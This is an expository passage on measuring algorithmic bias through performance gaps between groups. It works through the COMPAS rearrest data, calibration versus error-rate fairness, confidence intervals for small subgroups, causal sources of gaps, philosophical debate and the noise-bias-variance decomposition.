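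Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. For the error rates, the reporters treated any medium or high score as a flag, since Northpointe's own guide said that such scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. They left out people with less than two years of records, or meant to. These are the results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants who remained, with the gaps taken from unrounded figures:

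| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 | |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 532 | 461 | |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 | |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 | |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 19.7 |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 3.2 |

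Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high risk score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score. Criminal history explains some but not all of this difference. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

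Northpointe rejected the analysis. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* blames the finding on statistical and technical errors, and introduces a formal report arguing that COMPAS has "predictive parity", which means an equal PPV for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who were outside the company, defended COMPAS on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% with medium scores, and 73% and 75% with high scores. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) found rearrest rates of 60% for white and 61% for Black defendants who scored 7, so a judge could interpret that score the same way whatever the defendant's race.

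Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the tool on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed these scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided. That is a fair criticism of the county, which was using the scales before trial, but it doesn't make the error rates wrong. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that the disparity grew when only high scores counted as flags, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

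In the same response, ProPublica misinterpreted the likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate), which it had calculated as 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its table shows the reverse, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending, compared with 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises a group's starting odds of reoffending, and those odds were higher for Black defendants.

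Apart from that, ProPublica and Northpointe both had their main figures right. In these data, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, so the factor p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, its false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica compared the scores given to defendants with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared how often defendants with similar scores were rearrested.

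ProPublica later covered the mathematics and, in its headline, called such bias "mathematically inevitable". That is too strong if it suggests that nobody could have reduced the gap. Some imbalance is unavoidable when PPVs are equal and base rates differ, but its size depends on the tool, and a more accurate tool could make fewer errors of both kinds.

A county could also accept an unequal PPV. Chouldechova calculated that with equal PPVs, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. Letting the PPVs differ by even a few points would allow many more combinations of error rates, which the county could reach by, for example, setting a separate threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to doing this by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants, which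 they think would violate equal treatment. They would rather reduce the harm of a wrong flag, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

Both sides were also using faulty data. Barenstein (2019) pointed out in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have had two years of records by the time ProPublica collected them. The reporters had dropped people scored after that date if they had no new arrest, but kept 998 who did. Removing the 998 lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and also lowers the PPVs. The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates hardly change. Correcting the error therefore changes Northpointe's figures more than it changes ProPublica's main finding.

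A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of offending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could lead to more arrests for the same behaviour. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many of the people in the "not rearrested" rows may have reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, every rate in the table could be misleading.

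### Bias on which measure?

Whether COMPAS shows algorithmic bias under the performance definition depends on which measure of performance is used. The gap between Black and white defendants is 21.4 points for the false positive rate and 3.2 points for accuracy. ProPublica also estimated how often the score correctly ranks two defendants by risk, and got 62.5% for white and 62.3% for Black defendants, a gap of 0.2 points. Gadhoumi and colleagues' definition mentions accuracy and calibration, two of the measures on which COMPAS looks best. Overall accuracy hides the disparity because it counts both kinds of error together, and the tool made more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for white defendants.

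To be useful, a claim of algorithmic bias has to include the measure, the label and, for error rates, the threshold. If a gap on any measure were enough, nearly every imperfect system would be biased whenever base rates differ between groups, and a buyer or a court would learn very little from hearing that a system is biased.

The choice of metric should depend on what the system is for. The false positive rate matters most to the person being scored if a flag can keep them in jail, while the false negative rate matters most if a flag brings a call from a nurse. When a patient and her doctor only want to know her risk, calibration is the natural choice. Auditors should choose the metric before they see the results, since otherwise a vendor can pick the one that shows the smallest gap and a critic the one that shows the largest.

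Even with a suitable measure, the figures can be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested readmission models on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. The models missed a larger share of readmissions among white and higher-income patients, but had more false positives and more errors overall among Black and low-income patients. They were better calibrated for white patients, but ranked Black patients by risk at least as accurately as they ranked white patients. If flagged patients receive extra care, the false negative rates suggest that white patients are more often denied care they need. Wang and colleagues warn against taking that at face value, because the readmission label reflects gaps in care and differences in how people use hospitals.

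### When a gap is systematic

Any two groups will differ a little by chance. A gap is systematic if it would persist in a much larger sample of the same kinds of people, and a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it. For two separate groups with rates r₁ and r₂, based on n₁ and n₂ people, an approximate 95% interval is

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

Each n counts only the people used to calculate the rate, so for false positive rates it counts those without the outcome. For COMPAS, these are 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants, and the interval for the gap in false positive rates runs from 18.2 to 24.5 points. The interval for the 3.8-point gap in PPV runs from just below zero to 7.7 points, so chance could account for that gap. If ProPublica had found the same false positive rates in only 20 people from each group, the interval would have run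 from about −7 to 50 points, and we could not have told which group fared worse.

Real audits can include groups this small. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines an early warning system and reports results for 42 people of unknown gender. The system identified 67% of those who had the outcome, with a 95% interval of 44% to 88%. The published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 had the outcome, and that the system identified 12 of them.

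That interval comes from the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the existing records and measures how much the result varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable for extremely small samples. If a system wrongly flags none of ten people, every new sample drawn from those ten will also contain no false positives, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The simple formula for a single rate gives the same interval. The Wilson interval, which the software toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for measures such as accuracy and sensitivity, runs from 0% to about 28%.

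A test can miss a serious performance gap when a group is small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a gap of 0.15 in a subgroup and detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved, which is better than the common practice of reporting "no significant difference" as good news. An auditor can then collect more data or merge similar groups. If neither is possible, the paper suggests using other kinds of evidence, such as which features the system uses and how staff have acted on its output.

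Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines characteristics, but combining them can reveal gaps that separate comparisons miss. Suppose a system wrongly flags 30% of Black women and white men and 10% of Black men and white women, with equal numbers in each group. The false positive rate is 20% for both races and both sexes, so an auditor who looks at race and sex separately finds no gap.

The number of comparisons grows quickly when an audit combines attributes. Five racial categories, two sexes and six age bands make 60 subgroups. If an auditor tests each for a gap at the usual 5% level and the system treats them all alike, about three will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 95%. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests, here giving a threshold of about 0.08%. This makes real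 gaps in small subgroups even harder to detect, so it helps to choose a few important combinations in advance and leave any gaps found in the others to be tested in a later study.

With a million people in each group, a gap of 0.2 points in an error rate is statistically significant, though it may make no practical difference. Flores and colleagues made this point in criticizing ProPublica, which had interpreted an interaction with a p-value of 0.0578 as a real racial difference in a sample of more than 10,000 defendants. They recommend reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval. This is good advice, but it does not support their argument about false positives, because that gap is large and its confidence interval is narrow.

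### The measures that clinical researchers use

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, reviewed the measures available for medicine. They searched five databases for work published from 2014 to 2024, screened 820 records and included 42 studies. These studies contained 63 fairness measures, only 19 of them proposed specifically for health care.

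Of the 63 measures, 48 compare performance against a recorded label. The other 15 ignore the label, and some of them only compare the share of each group that the system flags. Such measures can be useful if the label is suspect, but they don't measure a performance gap in the sense used here. Even a perfect model would flag different shares if the base rates differed.

More than half of the measures, 33, depend on a threshold. Matos and colleagues consider this a weakness, because researchers often choose thresholds without a clinical reason and changing the threshold can change the gap. They advise against comparing overall accuracy or "equalised odds", a popular measure that combines the two error rates into one criterion. They accept the separate error rates, with caution, if researchers report them together. To compare how well a model ranks patients, they prefer the area under the curve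 (AUC), the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. The AUC does not measure calibration, so they want a calibration measure alongside it and a calibration plot for each group.

Only one of the 63 measures, subgroup net benefit, was explicitly designed to capture whether using the model leads to better decisions. It credits the model for each patient it correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

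net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × w

The weight w is the odds at the threshold. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 20%, w is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one correct flag. In Paulus and Kent's example, with 80% sensitivity and specificity in both groups, this weight would give a net benefit of 12 correct flags per 100 patients in group A and 20.5 in group B. Group B's net benefit is higher because more of its patients are ill, so a gap on this measure need not be a fault in the model. Matos and colleagues recommend the measure where it has a clear clinical rationale, but say it needs more testing.

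Matos and colleagues also found that studies rarely give confidence intervals for these measures, largely ignore how many patients a comparison needs, and usually examine one characteristic at a time. As a result, readers often cannot tell whether a published gap is systematic. Statistical significance also doesn't establish whether a gap matters clinically. A drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 between groups may have quite different clinical consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60. Matos and colleagues therefore prefer setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group to requiring equal performance, which a hospital could also achieve by making the model worse for the patients it serves best.

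## What a performance gap does and does not show

A systematic performance gap shows that a hospital's system works less well for one group on at least one measure. It doesn't show whether anything went wrong, because a gap can appear even when nobody could improve the data or the model. A system with no measurable gap can still be badly wrong about one group.

### Gaps under the best possible predictions

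Suppose half the people in group A have a 10% risk of some outcome and the other half have a 90% risk. In group B, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. A model predicts everyone's risk exactly and flags anyone above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 90% | 60% |
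| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The model is calibrated for both groups, and their base rates are equal, so this is not the conflict that Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. described. The gap arises because the risks are spread differently: outcomes are fairly predictable for everyone in group A and close to a coin toss for everyone in group B. With these features, no model could make fewer errors in group B. A developer could still close the gap by making the predictions for group A worse, for example by swapping the scores of 37.5% of its low-risk half with those of an equal number of people in its high-risk half. This would raise group A's error rate to 40%, the same as group B's, without helping anyone in group B.

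Economists and statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. How a decision-maker treats people right at the threshold shows what standard they apply. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups that face the same standard. Suppose police search everyone whose risk of carrying drugs is above 50%, and they find drugs on 90% of the people they search in group A and 60% in group B. They apply the same standard to both groups, even though the lower rate in group B makes it look as though they search its members on weaker evidence.

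Comparing success rates like this is a popular test for discrimination in lending, hiring and policing. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed an alternative that jointly estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates can give misleading results in practice.

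The same problem affects the COMPAS data. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, fitted their own model to the Broward County records to predict rearrest for a violent offence, which happened to 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants. The model ranked Black defendants slightly better (an AUC of 0.76, against 0.75), but their false positive rate was much higher. Worse information about Black defendants therefore doesn't explain the gap. The researchers then made the Black defendants' scores less informative by giving groups of high-risk and low-risk people their average score. The false positive rate fell, but it matched the white rate only when the AUC had dropped to 0.57, which is barely better than chance.

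A less destructive way to equalise the rates is to set separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that if 25% is the best threshold for everyone, equal rates require thresholds of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts their conclusion.) They argue that separate thresholds hurt both groups, because the county would detain white defendants too readily and release more high-risk people into Black communities. This argument holds only if arrests for violent crime are a fair measure of offending. They cite research finding that the racial mix of people arrested for violence matches what victims report, but they concede that drug arrests are much less reliable.

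A group's false positive rate can fall when its treatment gets worse. Suppose police in Broward County had also arrested 1,000 Black people for minor drug offences, all of whom got low scores and did not reoffend. ProPublica's false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 44.8% to 28.8%.

Whether group B's less informative features are data bias depends on why they are less informative. A doctor can't measure a patient's risk directly, as she measures blood pressure. As Paulus and Kent point out, a model can only estimate it from the outcomes of other people with similar features, and a different choice of features gives the same patient a different risk. "Exactly the right risk" therefore means the right risk for people with those recorded features.

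Perhaps the patients in group B use several hospitals, each of which holds only part of their history, and complete histories would sort them into 10% and 90% risks too. The records then represent group B worse than group A, which is data bias even though every score is calibrated. Or perhaps the outcome in group B depends more on luck, and better records would not improve the predictions. The developer may also have left out useful facts they had about group B, which is a design fault. The table would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to look for further facts about group B and see whether they better separate its high-risk members from its low-risk ones.

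### Flaws that leave no gap

Suppose that among both insured and uninsured patients, half have a recorded readmission rate of 10% and half have a rate of 40%. Every insured patient who relapses returns to the hospital, but only half of the uninsured patients who relapse do, so the true relapse risks of the uninsured are 20% and 80%. A model trained on the records gives both groups scores of 10% and 40%. Measured against those records, its AUC and calibration are identical for the two groups, as are its error rates and PPV at every threshold. If nurses call everyone with a score of 15% or more, half of the uninsured patients miss a call that their true risk warrants.

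Paulus and Kent give two medical examples. Doctors diagnose more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they look harder for them there. A model trained on diagnoses could direct still more screening to the same communities, which would produce more diagnoses to train on. Hospitals that withdraw care sooner have higher death rates. A model trained on those deaths could classify similar patients as beyond help and lead doctors to withdraw care from them earlier. In both cases, as with the health-cost algorithm, the predictions could match the records equally well for every group.

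Calibration can also hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, who mostly live in postcodes with high default rates. It scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank rejects nearly every Black applicant, including many who would have repaid. An auditor who looked at false positive rates would at least see that something needed explaining. Calibration is therefore not a safe replacement for the other measures.

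### Which gaps to expect

If a sound model can show gaps, an auditor needs to know which ones to expect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected gaps from causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In some graphs the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, and in others the outcome causes the features, as an illness causes its symptoms. Group membership is linked to the features or the outcome through unobserved factors that differ between groups, such as living conditions, but is not itself a cause of anything in these graphs.

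There are four basic cases:

- *Covariate shift*: the groups have different features, but the same features carry the same risk. One group may simply be older.
- *Outcome shift*: the groups have the same mix of features, but the same features carry different risks. One group may breathe dirtier air that nobody recorded.
- *Label shift*: the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
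- *Presentation shift*: the outcome is equally common in both groups but looks different, as when an illness causes different symptoms in women and men.

Pfohl and colleagues then consider a *Bayes-optimal* model, whose score is the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. Its performance depends on the graph and on whether the inputs include the person's group.

| Graph | Does a score mean the same risk in each group? | Are error rates equal? | What accounts for a gap? |
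|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Not in general | Different features |
| Outcome shift | Only if group is an input | Not in general | Different scores, if group is an input |
| Label shift | Only if group is an input | Only if group is not an input | Different base rates, if group is not an input; different scores, if it is |
| Presentation shift | Only if group is an input | Not in general | Different scores, if group is an input |

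Graphs that combine two shifts behave like outcome shift. None of the graphs guarantees equal average performance, even for an ideal model with unlimited data.

Label shift shows how misleading equal error rates can be. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulation of it, 50% of one group and 10% of the other have the outcome. The single feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people with the outcome and on −1 for people without it. These settings are enough to calculate how an ideal model would perform with a threshold of 50%:

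| | Group not an input: 50% group | Group not an input: 10% group | Group an input: 50% group | Group an input: 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| False negative rate | 28.2% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 53.9% |
| True risk at a score of 50% | 70% | 21% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who insisted on equal error rates would reject the model whose scores are correct for everyone and approve the one whose score of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 70% in one group and 21% in the other.

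Pfohl and colleagues simulated seven settings, training each model on 50,000 cases and testing it on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Adding group membership to the inputs improved predictions except under covariate shift and in a setting where the features alone almost revealed the group. In every setting, models with that input were calibrated for both groups.

### When people are missing from the data

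Under selection bias, unlike in the cases so far, the data do not represent the people on whom the hospital will use the model. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, people without the outcome have an 80% chance of entering the data. People with the outcome have a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people with a true risk of 50%. The records include 250 people with the outcome and 400 without it from the first group, so its recorded risk is 38%. They include only 125 with the outcome and 400 without it from the second, so its recorded risk is 24%. A model that fits the records perfectly will give the two groups these different scores even though their true risks are equal. It will also pass a calibration test on the same records, because the test data omit the same people.

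Some kinds of selection cause less error. If selection depends only on the model's inputs, an ideal model still gives the right risks for the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, a model that has group among its inputs will be wrong by the same amount for everyone with the same score. In another of the simulations, in both groups, people with the outcome are twice as likely to enter the data, so the model gives a score of 67% to people whose true risk is 50%. But when selection depends on the outcome together with group or features, good performance on the records does not guarantee good performance in the full population.

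Pfohl and colleagues checked three such mechanisms by training models on 50,000 selected cases and testing them on 20,000 cases from the full population. Calibration failed where the theory predicted it would. A real hospital usually has no data from the full population, so it must make assumptions about who is missing and why.

### Comparing like with like

When the data are representative, an auditor can test whether a known difference between groups accounts for a gap. Pfohl and colleagues do this with a weighted evaluation. They choose a variable V, such as age, and weight everyone in the population by the probability that a person with that value of V belongs to the group in question. The weighted population then has the same distribution of V as the group, and they compare the two:

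T = performance in the group − performance in the weighted population

If T is zero, V accounts for the gap between the group and the population.

Suppose two groups of patients are the same size, but the first is 80% young and the second is 20% young. In both, younger patients have a 10% risk and older patients a 70% risk. An ideal model with a 50% threshold is wrong about 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones, so its error rate is 14% in the first group and 26% in the second. To examine the second group, an auditor weights each younger patient in both groups by 0.2 and each older patient by 0.8. The weighted population also has an error rate of 26%, so T is zero and age accounts for the gap.

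A bad model can still get a T of zero. Suppose a careless developer's model is wrong about 50% of older patients in both groups. The groups' error rates become 18% and 42%, and the gap doubles from 12 points to 24. T is still zero, although half of the gap now comes from a fault the developer could fix. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this and recommend weighted evaluation alongside the ordinary comparison. The method also fails when a patient's group can be inferred from the features. The weights are then close to 1 for the group's own members and 0 for everyone else, so the test compares the group with itself and T is zero by construction.

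Pfohl and colleagues also applied the method to Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict which of 950,197 working adults earned more than $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white people. The other task was to predict which of 729,432 people on low incomes had public health insurance. That share ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people. For income, the features accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs helped only a little. For insurance, the features did not generally account for the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Race and ethnicity therefore provided information about insurance that age, schooling and the other recorded features did not.

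The group labelled "Other" made up under 1% of the income data, and the same score meant something different for its members than for other people. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted these people badly because there were so few of them.

A gap can also be explained without being justified. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean. It predicted lower chances of success for Black and Hispanic women, probably because of differences in income, education and insurance, and so steered them towards further surgery. Its developers removed race in 2021. The recorded difference could have been real, but treating race as a fixed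 risk factor hid causes that people might have been able to change.

### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a gap in error rates is unfair when nothing else is wrong. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that it is not. He imagines a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in Section 2, four of them wrongly. A B is therefore right 80% of the time in both sections. But 10% of the students who deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2. Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in Section 2, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

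According to Long, Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher marked both sections in the same way and a B in either section had a 20% chance of being wrong. If unequal error rates give nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has grounds for complaint, and without such grounds there is no unfairness.

The weak point in Long's argument is the claim about Filbert's preference. A student who knows only that his paper deserves an A has a 40% chance of a B in Section 2 and a 10% chance in Section 1, which seems a good reason to prefer Section 1. Long is right if the teacher marks without knowing the section and the A papers in Section 2 happen to be closer to the borderline, since Filbert's paper would then get a B in either section. He is wrong if the teacher expects weaker work from Section 2 and marks doubtful papers down. Patty and Penn (2023),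 in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, show that under certain conditions equal error rates are equivalent to envy freeness, an economic standard that is met when nobody would rather be in someone else's position. Whether Filbert has grounds for envy depends on how the errors come about, and the counts don't show this because they are the same in both cases.

Long also argues that equalising false positive rates would sometimes require absurd decisions. Suppose a county gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest instead of jailing them. To equalise the rates, it would have to raise the threshold for Black defendants and refuse them money that equally risky white defendants received. One could reply that the measure was never meant for such cases, because a false positive that brings cash harms nobody. That reply doesn't apply to the course example, where equalising the rates would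 mean raising grades in Section 2 or lowering them in Section 1 for reasons unrelated to the students' work.

Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all but one of eleven statistical criteria of fairness at once, the exception being calibration, even when base rates are equal. In his example, people receive coins with different chances of landing heads, and the algorithm predicts each result from the coin's known chance. The predictions for groups A and B above work the same way. They violate seven of the eleven criteria, but reading group B's coins correctly does not treat the group unfairly.

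*People Are Not Coins*, a reply summarised on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, accepts that these criteria are not necessary for fairness in every system. It argues that Hedden's reasoning doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the criteria may be necessary for some of them. A coin's chance of landing heads belongs to that coin, while a defendant's score is an average over other people who share his recorded features. Someone may have chosen or measured those features badly for his group. Hedden's example shows that a gap does not prove unfairness, but it assumes that the faults an auditor looks for are absent.

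Hellman (2020) takes a middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness concerns how we treat people. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups. She does not consider a difference in this ratio unfair in itself, but she takes it as a reason to suspect biased data or a system that compounds an earlier injustice. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool's errors tend to count against Black defendants and in favour of white defendants. The ratio is 1 for both group A and group B, so Hellman's test correctly gives no reason for suspicion. It does give one for the ideal model under label shift, where the ratios are 1 and 0.03.

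Hedden also allows that a gap may be some evidence of unfairness, so his view is closer to Hellman's than it first appears. The strength of that evidence depends on how often sound systems show similar gaps. Groups usually differ in base rate or in spread of risk, and gaps in error rates are then common whether or not the system is flawed, so finding one should change an auditor's mind only a little. A calibration gap is stronger evidence of a problem with the model. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with over 60% for men with the same score. An ideal model that took sex into account would not have shown that difference.

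Long would reserve the word "bias" for miscalibration and unsuitable thresholds. The performance definition also includes gaps in error rates, whether or not they are unfair.

Who a performance gap harms also depends on whether the prediction is polar. Paulus and Kent call predictions positively polar when a high score brings something people want, such as an organ, and negatively polar when it brings something they want to avoid, such as quarantine. Suppose the model for groups A and B guides a choice of treatment, a non-polar use in which both kinds of error harm the patient. Group B is then worse off, and the hospital should look for a more informative test. If a flag instead means quarantine, the hospital confines half of each group. It confines 40% of the healthy people in group B, compared with 10% in group A, but it also leaves more of group B's infectious people free. Adding up the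 harm requires facts about quarantine and infection as well as error rates. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues more broadly that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

### Real differences and test bias in education

Educational testing has dealt with much the same problem since the 1960s. According to Long, Hunter and Schmidt had observed by 1976 that two definitions of test bias, roughly calibration and equal false positive rates, almost always conflict. If one group of pupils gets lower marks in mathematics, those pupils may have learned less, perhaps because their schools were worse, or the test may measure their knowledge badly. Specialists in testing call a real difference in ability *impact*. To look for bias, they compare pupils of equal ability from different groups. If pupils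 from one group are still less likely to answer a question correctly, the question shows *differential item functioning*. For example, a problem about golf scores might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at arithmetic.

In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) argues that such comparisons can detect a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. According to the 2014 professional standards for testing, which she quotes, in most cases a difference "may be some combination of real differences and bias". She recommends drawing a causal graph with two routes from group to answer, a permissible one through ability and an unfair direct one. Separating the two requires an accurate graph and a judgement about which routes are legitimate for that test.

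The comparison also depends on a measure of ability, which usually comes from the rest of the test. If every question disadvantages the same pupils equally, pupils with equal marks do not have equal ability, and no single question stands out. The test mark then has the same problem as the readmission label had for the uninsured patients.

### How people judge gaps with different explanations

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether the explanation for a gap changes how fair it seems. They asked people to imagine a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each of 28 questions gave some combination of how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately and how much training data each race had. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. For example, if the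 separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, the three systems were 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, and 88% for one and 78% for the other.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated the systems with equal accuracy as fairer. When the separate models' accuracy differed by 10 points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average fairness rating. It scored significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the system that gave both the higher accuracy was less certain.

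The amount of data for each race also seemed to affect ratings. When the race with lower accuracy had three or 20 times as much data as the other, a shortage of data could not explain its lower accuracy, and participants rated the unequal system significantly higher in three of four comparisons. When the race with higher accuracy had the extra data, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept a gap more readily when they attribute it to the difficulty of the task rather than to unbalanced data. That is plausible, but a significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the conditions differ.

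The preference for keeping the gap seems odd, because a system that is 88% accurate for both races is better for Race B than one that is 88% and 78% accurate, and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' results as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that the better system was achievable, in which case they were judging realism as much as fairness. Of the 380 people who began the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the checks for attention and consistency. The researchers recruited participants largely through a university's computing department, graduate residences and data science groups, so patients of the less well-served race might judge the same gap differently.

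## Dividing a gap among its sources mathematically

A hard task and a shortage of data can both contribute to the same gap. How much each contributes matters because more data can only reduce the part caused by the shortage. Two research teams have each written a gap as a sum with one term for each kind of source. One team divides a gap in prediction error, and the other divides a gap in average scores.

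### Noise, statistical bias and variance

If the invented hospital had trained its readmission model on a different year's patients, the same procedure would have given slightly different predictions. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, build this into their account of error. For patients with a given set of features, they distinguish four quantities:

- Y is what happens to a patient.
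- y* is the best possible prediction from those features. For squared error, this is the average outcome of everyone who shares them.
- ŷ is the prediction of a model trained on one particular sample.
- ỹ is the average of ŷ over all the samples the hospital might have drawn.

The error Y − ŷ equals (Y − y*) + (y* − ỹ) + (ỹ − ŷ). Squaring this gives three squares and some products of different brackets. The products average zero, because Y equals y* on average, ŷ equals ỹ on average, and a new patient's luck has nothing to do with which sample trained the model. Only the squares remain:

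average (Y − ŷ)² = average (Y − y*)² + (y* − ỹ)² + average (ỹ − ŷ)²

The first term on the right is *noise*, the error that no model using these features could avoid. The second is *statistical bias*, here squared, which measures how far the typical model is from the best prediction. The third is *variance*, the instability of the predictions from one training sample to another. Averaging each term over a group's members gives that group's error as N + B + V, and subtracting one group's error from the other's gives

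gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Here is an invented example:

| | Noise | Statistical bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Group 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Two-thirds of the gap comes from variance, which more training records would reduce, especially records from group 1. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of records, tripling group 1's records would cut its variance to 0.03 and the gap to 0.03. The remaining gap is statistical bias, which more records won't remove. It arises when the form of the model suits one group better than the other, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. A more flexible model can reduce this bias, but it follows its sample more closely, which can increase the variance. The groups in this example don't differ in noise; if they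 did, reducing that difference would require new variables.

Noise accounted for the whole gap between groups A and B in the previous section. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap without new information only by adding statistical bias or variance. They observe that most methods for enforcing equal errors do this, and they think it makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

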